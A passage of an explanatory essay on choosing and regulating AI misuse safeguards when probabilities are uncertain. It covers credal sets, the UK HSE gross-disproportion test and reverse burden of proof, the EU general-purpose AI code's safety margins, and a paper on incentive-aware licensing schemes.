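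The rule is dangerous when no safeguards are in place. If they were free, the funder would adopt one, because each averts some harm on every distribution. Suppose instead that each costs as much as averting 4.8 units of harm elsewhere. Classifiers and weight security then each have a net benefit between –1.8 and 2.2 units, depending on the distribution, while screening loses 0.3 units and identity checks lose more. Each safeguard is worse than nothing on at least one distribution, so the funder buys none and stays unprotected. As with the successive offers, judging each purchase separately forgoes a sure gain, since buying both classifiers and weight security would gain 0.4 units on every distribution.

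It may also be unclear what the status quo is. Before a developer releases a new model, one could describe the status quo as no release or as a planned release without the safeguard. The first description puts the burden of proof on those who want to release the model, and the second puts it on those who want to protect the public. The developer should not be able to choose between these descriptions. A regulator could specify a protected default in advance, such as keeping the model unreleased until someone has chosen a safeguard.

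### Recording the choice

These methods disagree in the example. Gamma-maximin selects screening for harm averted, while a target of 5 selects the even split. The narrow set for low stakes selects classifiers, and counting the harm that remains can select weight security. Someone who chooses the method after seeing the survivors can therefore buy whichever one she already wanted. To prevent this, the funder should choose her method first and keep a short record in this order:

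1. *The set.* She writes down that p lies between 0.3 and 0.7, who chose those limits and why, before anyone calculates which safeguards survive.
2. *The tie-breaking rule.* She states the rule and who had the authority to choose it. For example, she might choose the survivor with the highest lower expectation of harm averted. If she plans to pick or draw lots, she says so.
3. *The rejected options.* She names an alternative that beats each one. Screening beats identity checks on both routes. If screening later becomes unavailable, she has to check the rejection again.
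4. *The choice.* Under this rule she buys screening, or the even split if dividing the money loses less than 10 percent of its effect.
5. *The date of review.* She sets a date, perhaps six months away or before the next model's release, and says what would bring it forward. Evidence more than 2.33 times as likely on one route as on the other would be enough to settle the comparison between classifiers and weight security.

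## How can a pass-or-fail safety requirement be applied to a range?

A regulator often has an easier question than the funder, who has to work out which safeguard is best. The regulator only needs to know whether a particular safeguard is good enough, or whether a developer should have paid for one it left out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests building AI regulation on this kind of test. Developers would model the risk, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits.

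An exact probability settles whether a safeguard meets the requirement, but a credal set can leave it undecided. A safeguard passes if its lower expectation meets the requirement, fails if its upper expectation falls short, and is undecided otherwise, so it can be judged without comparing it with other safeguards. Suppose a rule requires a safeguard to avert at least 4 units of harm in expectation, and p, the probability that the next attempt comes through the hosted service, is again between 0.3 and 0.7. Supplier screening averts 4.5 units whatever p is, so it passes. Identity checks avert at most 3.1, so they fail. Classifiers avert between 3 and 7 units and reach 4 only if p is at least 0.4, so they are undecided.

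### When is a cost grossly disproportionate?

British workplace safety law has a test that fits this pattern. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner is excused only by showing "a gross disproportion between them".

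The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces this law. In HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, an analyst divides the cost of a measure by its benefit, and if the result is above a "disproportion factor", the measure is not worth its cost. HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis has no formula for the factor, only rules of thumb. Costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones.

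Suppose we can express the cost of classifiers in the same units as the harm they avert, and that the factor is 3.

| Cost | Cost divided by benefit | Must the developer buy classifiers? |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1 to 2.7 | Yes, for every plausible p |
| 12 | 1.7 to 4 | Undecided |
| 25 | 3.6 to 8.3 | No, for every plausible p |

At a cost of 12, the developer must buy classifiers if p is at least 0.4. But the choice of factor can matter more than the value of p. With a factor of 10, the developer must buy them at every plausible p, because the ratio never exceeds 4. A regulator who can justify a high factor for severe misuse may therefore have no undecided cases.

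Assessing safeguards together can also settle the matter. If weight security also costs 12, the developer must buy it if p is 0.6 or lower. Neither purchase is compulsory at every plausible p, but at least one of them always is. Together, the two safeguards cost 24 and avert 10 units whatever p is, a ratio of 2.4, so the pair passes the test on every distribution. In its principles for inspectors, HSE expects firms to adopt the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without a grossly disproportionate cost. HSE compares each option with the present situation, so a developer that has neither safeguard cannot assume it already has classifiers and then object that adding weight security could cost 12 units to avert only 3.

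HSE also refuses to consider whether a particular firm can afford a measure. The funder had to choose between safeguards because she could pay for only one, but a developer could not use that as an excuse under this law.

### How HSE treats uncertain figures

HSE's guidance handles uncertain figures in much the same way, though it does not mention credal sets. The checklist describes a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating the risk is worth about £9,300 over the plant's 25-year life. If that figure is multiplied by a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000.

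Now suppose that the chance of an explosion could be three times higher or lower than estimated, and that the only way to eliminate the risk costs £150,000. This is 16 times the estimated benefit, which exceeds the disproportion factor of 10 by a factor of 1.6. According to the checklist, when inputs could be wrong by a factor of 3, exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that is not a "compelling indication" that the company may refuse, unless the analysis already used the extreme value. The company could therefore refuse on these grounds only if the cost were above about £278,000, which is ten times the benefit at the top of the range. HSE's advice thus amounts to using the upper expectation of the benefit.

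Applying a higher factor to the top of a range may count the same uncertainty twice. HSE thinks using a higher factor for greater risks also compensates "to some extent for imprecision" in the figures. If a regulator raises the factor because the evidence is poor and then applies it to the top of a wide range, a developer can fairly complain. The regulator could avoid this by basing the factor on how severe the harm would be and using the range to represent the uncertainty.

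Under HSE's system, a firm also can't use the arithmetic to argue against established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. If regulators came to treat classifiers as good practice for hosted models, a developer could no longer justify leaving them out by calculating that p might be below 0.4. HSE adds that a practice is not necessarily good just because a whole industry follows it.

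### Who has to prove what

The law settles the undecided case by placing the burden of proof on one side. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40*, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing more was not reasonably practicable. A developer in this position who left out classifiers costing 12 would have to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate. It could not show this with evidence that allows any p from 0.3 to 0.7, so it should have bought them. If the prosecution instead had to prove that buying them was reasonably practicable, it would fail on the same evidence.

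English courts require an accused person who bears such a burden to prove the point on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than proving it on every plausible distribution. The developer would still fail to meet this standard, because its evidence gives no weights to the values of p and so can't show that p is more likely than not to be below 0.4.

In 1975, a member of the UK Parliament asked for the burden of proof to move to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused because defendants' duty already required them to consider what protection was practicable. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* reports that a 2002 Court of Appeal decision appears to have settled conflicting rulings on the Act's reverse-burden section. Walker's reason applies well to AI, where the developer has the test results and chose the safeguards.

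### Limits on harm and the EU's safety margin

A regulator can also set a limit on the harm that remains. In the funder's count of remaining harm, weight security left 10 units and classifiers left 6 to 14. With a limit of 12, weight security passes, but the result for classifiers is undecided because they pass only if p is at least 0.4. If the regulator lowers the limit to 9, weight security fails on every plausible distribution, while classifiers still pass if p is at least 0.55. These tests can't replace a ranking, because a safeguard that is certain to meet one limit can be certain to fail a stricter one that its rival might meet.

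The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, handles uncertainty with a safety margin. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code set criteria for acceptable risk, apply them with a margin, and proceed with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. The margin must account for "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, in the risk assessments and in "the effectiveness of safety and security mitigations". One example is "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted".

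The chapter requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. Suppose a developer estimates p at 0.5 and adds a margin of 2 units to every safeguard. On that estimate, classifiers and weight security each leave 10 units, so with the margin both just meet a limit of 12. But classifiers could leave as many as 14 units, so they need a margin of 4 to cover the whole range for p, while weight security needs none. Setting the margin separately for each safeguard seems closer to what the code requires, since safeguards differ in how uncertain their effects are.

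Developers must also report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for proceeding would no longer hold. For classifiers with a limit of 12, one such condition is that p falls below 0.4.

The code thus puts the burden on developers, but it also lets them judge first whether they have met it. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, but complains that compliance still depends partly on developers' own criteria, such as what counts as a conclusive evaluation or when to stop testing, which they don't have to disclose as decisions. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some clauses let developers argue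 that their model adds little to existing risk, but the office will accept these only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*.

### Licences that only compliant developers want

A developer knows more about its system than a regulator does, so the regulator may be unable to check the developer's judgement. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) ask when a regulator can design rules under which only compliant developers want to enter the market. Their answer uses a credal set that contains the distributions of test results that break the requirement, rather than the probabilities that someone finds plausible.

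In the model, the regulator sees only test results, while the developer knows how likely its system is to produce each result. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers a choice of licences, each of which sets how much the developer may earn after each possible result, up to a cap. The developer chooses the licence with the highest expected earnings and enters only if those earnings exceed the fee. The scheme is perfect if every compliant developer expects a profit and no other developer does.

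Suppose a system must have a probability above 0.9 of passing a test. The regulator charges a fee of 9 for a licence that allows the developer to earn 10 if the system passes and nothing if it fails. A developer whose system passes with probability x expects to earn 10x, which exceeds the fee only if x is above 0.9, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate x.

Singh and colleagues prove that a perfect scheme exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Convexity is needed because expected earnings average in the same way as probabilities. If two non-compliant developers can't profit from any licence, neither can a developer whose results are a mixture of theirs, so a perfect scheme requires that mixture to be non-compliant too. Conversely, for any distribution outside a closed convex set, some schedule of payments has a higher expected value under that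 distribution than under any distribution in the set. The regulator can rescale that schedule into a licence that is profitable for the compliant developer but not for non-compliant ones.

This creates a problem for a limit that systems must meet at every plausible p. Suppose simulated attacks can measure the harm a system leaves on each route, and the limit is 12 units. A system with classifiers leaves no harm on the service route and 20 units on the other, so it fails at p = 0.3, where it leaves 14. A system that leaves 20 units on the service route and none on the other fails at p = 0.7. But a developer that runs each system half the time leaves an average of 10 units on both routes and passes at every p. Any licence that is profitable for this developer is also profitable for a developer that runs only one of the failing systems, for at least one of the two, so no perfect scheme exists.

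Singh and colleagues raise the same difficulty for checklists, where failing any one item makes a developer non-compliant. They suggest two ways round it, and both have a cost in the example:

- The regulator could also prohibit every mixture of prohibited systems. A system would then have to leave less than about 8.6 units on average across the two routes. This would turn away weight security, which leaves 10 on each, even though it meets the limit at every plausible p.
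- The regulator could replace the requirement with a limit on a weighted average. With equal weights, classifiers would pass with an average of 10, but this is the same as assuming that p is 0.5.

The problem disappears if the regulator prohibits only systems that exceed the limit at every plausible p, because the prohibited set is then convex. So a perfect licensing scheme can exist if the rule gives developers the benefit of the doubt about p, but may not exist if the rule is stricter.

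### What the experiments tested

In a simulation, Singh and colleagues prohibited three distributions over three outcomes: (0.35, 0.35, 0.3), (0.35, 0.3, 0.35) and (0.3, 0.35, 0.35). A developer mixed them equally, which gave each outcome a probability of one third. A regulator that tested only against the three separate distributions granted a licence, while one that tested against all their mixtures gave the developer no reason to enter. The simulation illustrates the theorem, but whether the mixture deserved a licence depends on the rule's purpose. If average harm is what matters, mixing two systems can be a real improvement, as splitting the budget was for the funder.

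The next experiment used bird photographs in which 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training data appeared against water. A model trained in the usual way often relies on the background. The compliant developer used a training method that makes this less likely. The regulator prohibited mixtures of an ordinarily trained model and a random guesser. Setting up the test took 300 images. After that, the compliant developer's licence grew to the cap of 250, while the other developer never recovered its fee of 15. The difference came mainly from hard images, such as waterbirds on land. But the regulator already knew what kind of model to exclude, whereas misuse of AI may involve failures that nobody has listed.

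A third experiment limited the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions to 0.6. The regulator's measure overstated this difference, so a true difference of 0.5 gave an average reading of 0.58, which left little room for profit. Developers with a true difference of 0.5 might therefore not take part even though they met the limit, while those with a difference of 0.45 did. The bias acted as a safety margin that excluded some compliant developers.

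The scheme relies on developers knowing how their systems will perform and caring about expected profit, because it does not physically stop anyone from entering. If the fee is 15 and a licence pays either the cap of 250 or nothing, a non-compliant developer who entered anyway could still win the 250 up to 6 percent of the time. The scheme also needs test results that reveal the relevant harm, but no test of a model shows which route attackers will choose.

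### When several safeguards pass

With a limit of 14 units of remaining harm, classifiers, weight security and supplier screening all pass on every plausible distribution. Classifiers and weight security are still incomparable, so HSE's instruction to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk does not decide between them. A developer that can install only one safeguard needs a method for choosing among the surviving options.

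The width of the credal set affects developers differently depending on who bears the burden of proof. With a disproportion factor of 3, a developer must buy classifiers at any cost up to these amounts:

| Range for p | Harm averted | Developer bears the burden | Regulator bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 4 to 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 3 to 7 | 21 | 9 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 to 9 | 27 | 3 |

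A developer that bears the burden of proof wants a narrow range, so HSE asks firms to justify their sensitivity ranges or show that their inputs are cautious. Such a developer also has a reason to fund studies that might lower the top of the range for harm averted. If the regulator bears the burden, the developer wants a wide range and may exaggerate its ignorance, much as it might claim that safeguards can't be compared so that it can buy the cheapest. It also has a reason to avoid any study that might raise the bottom of the range.
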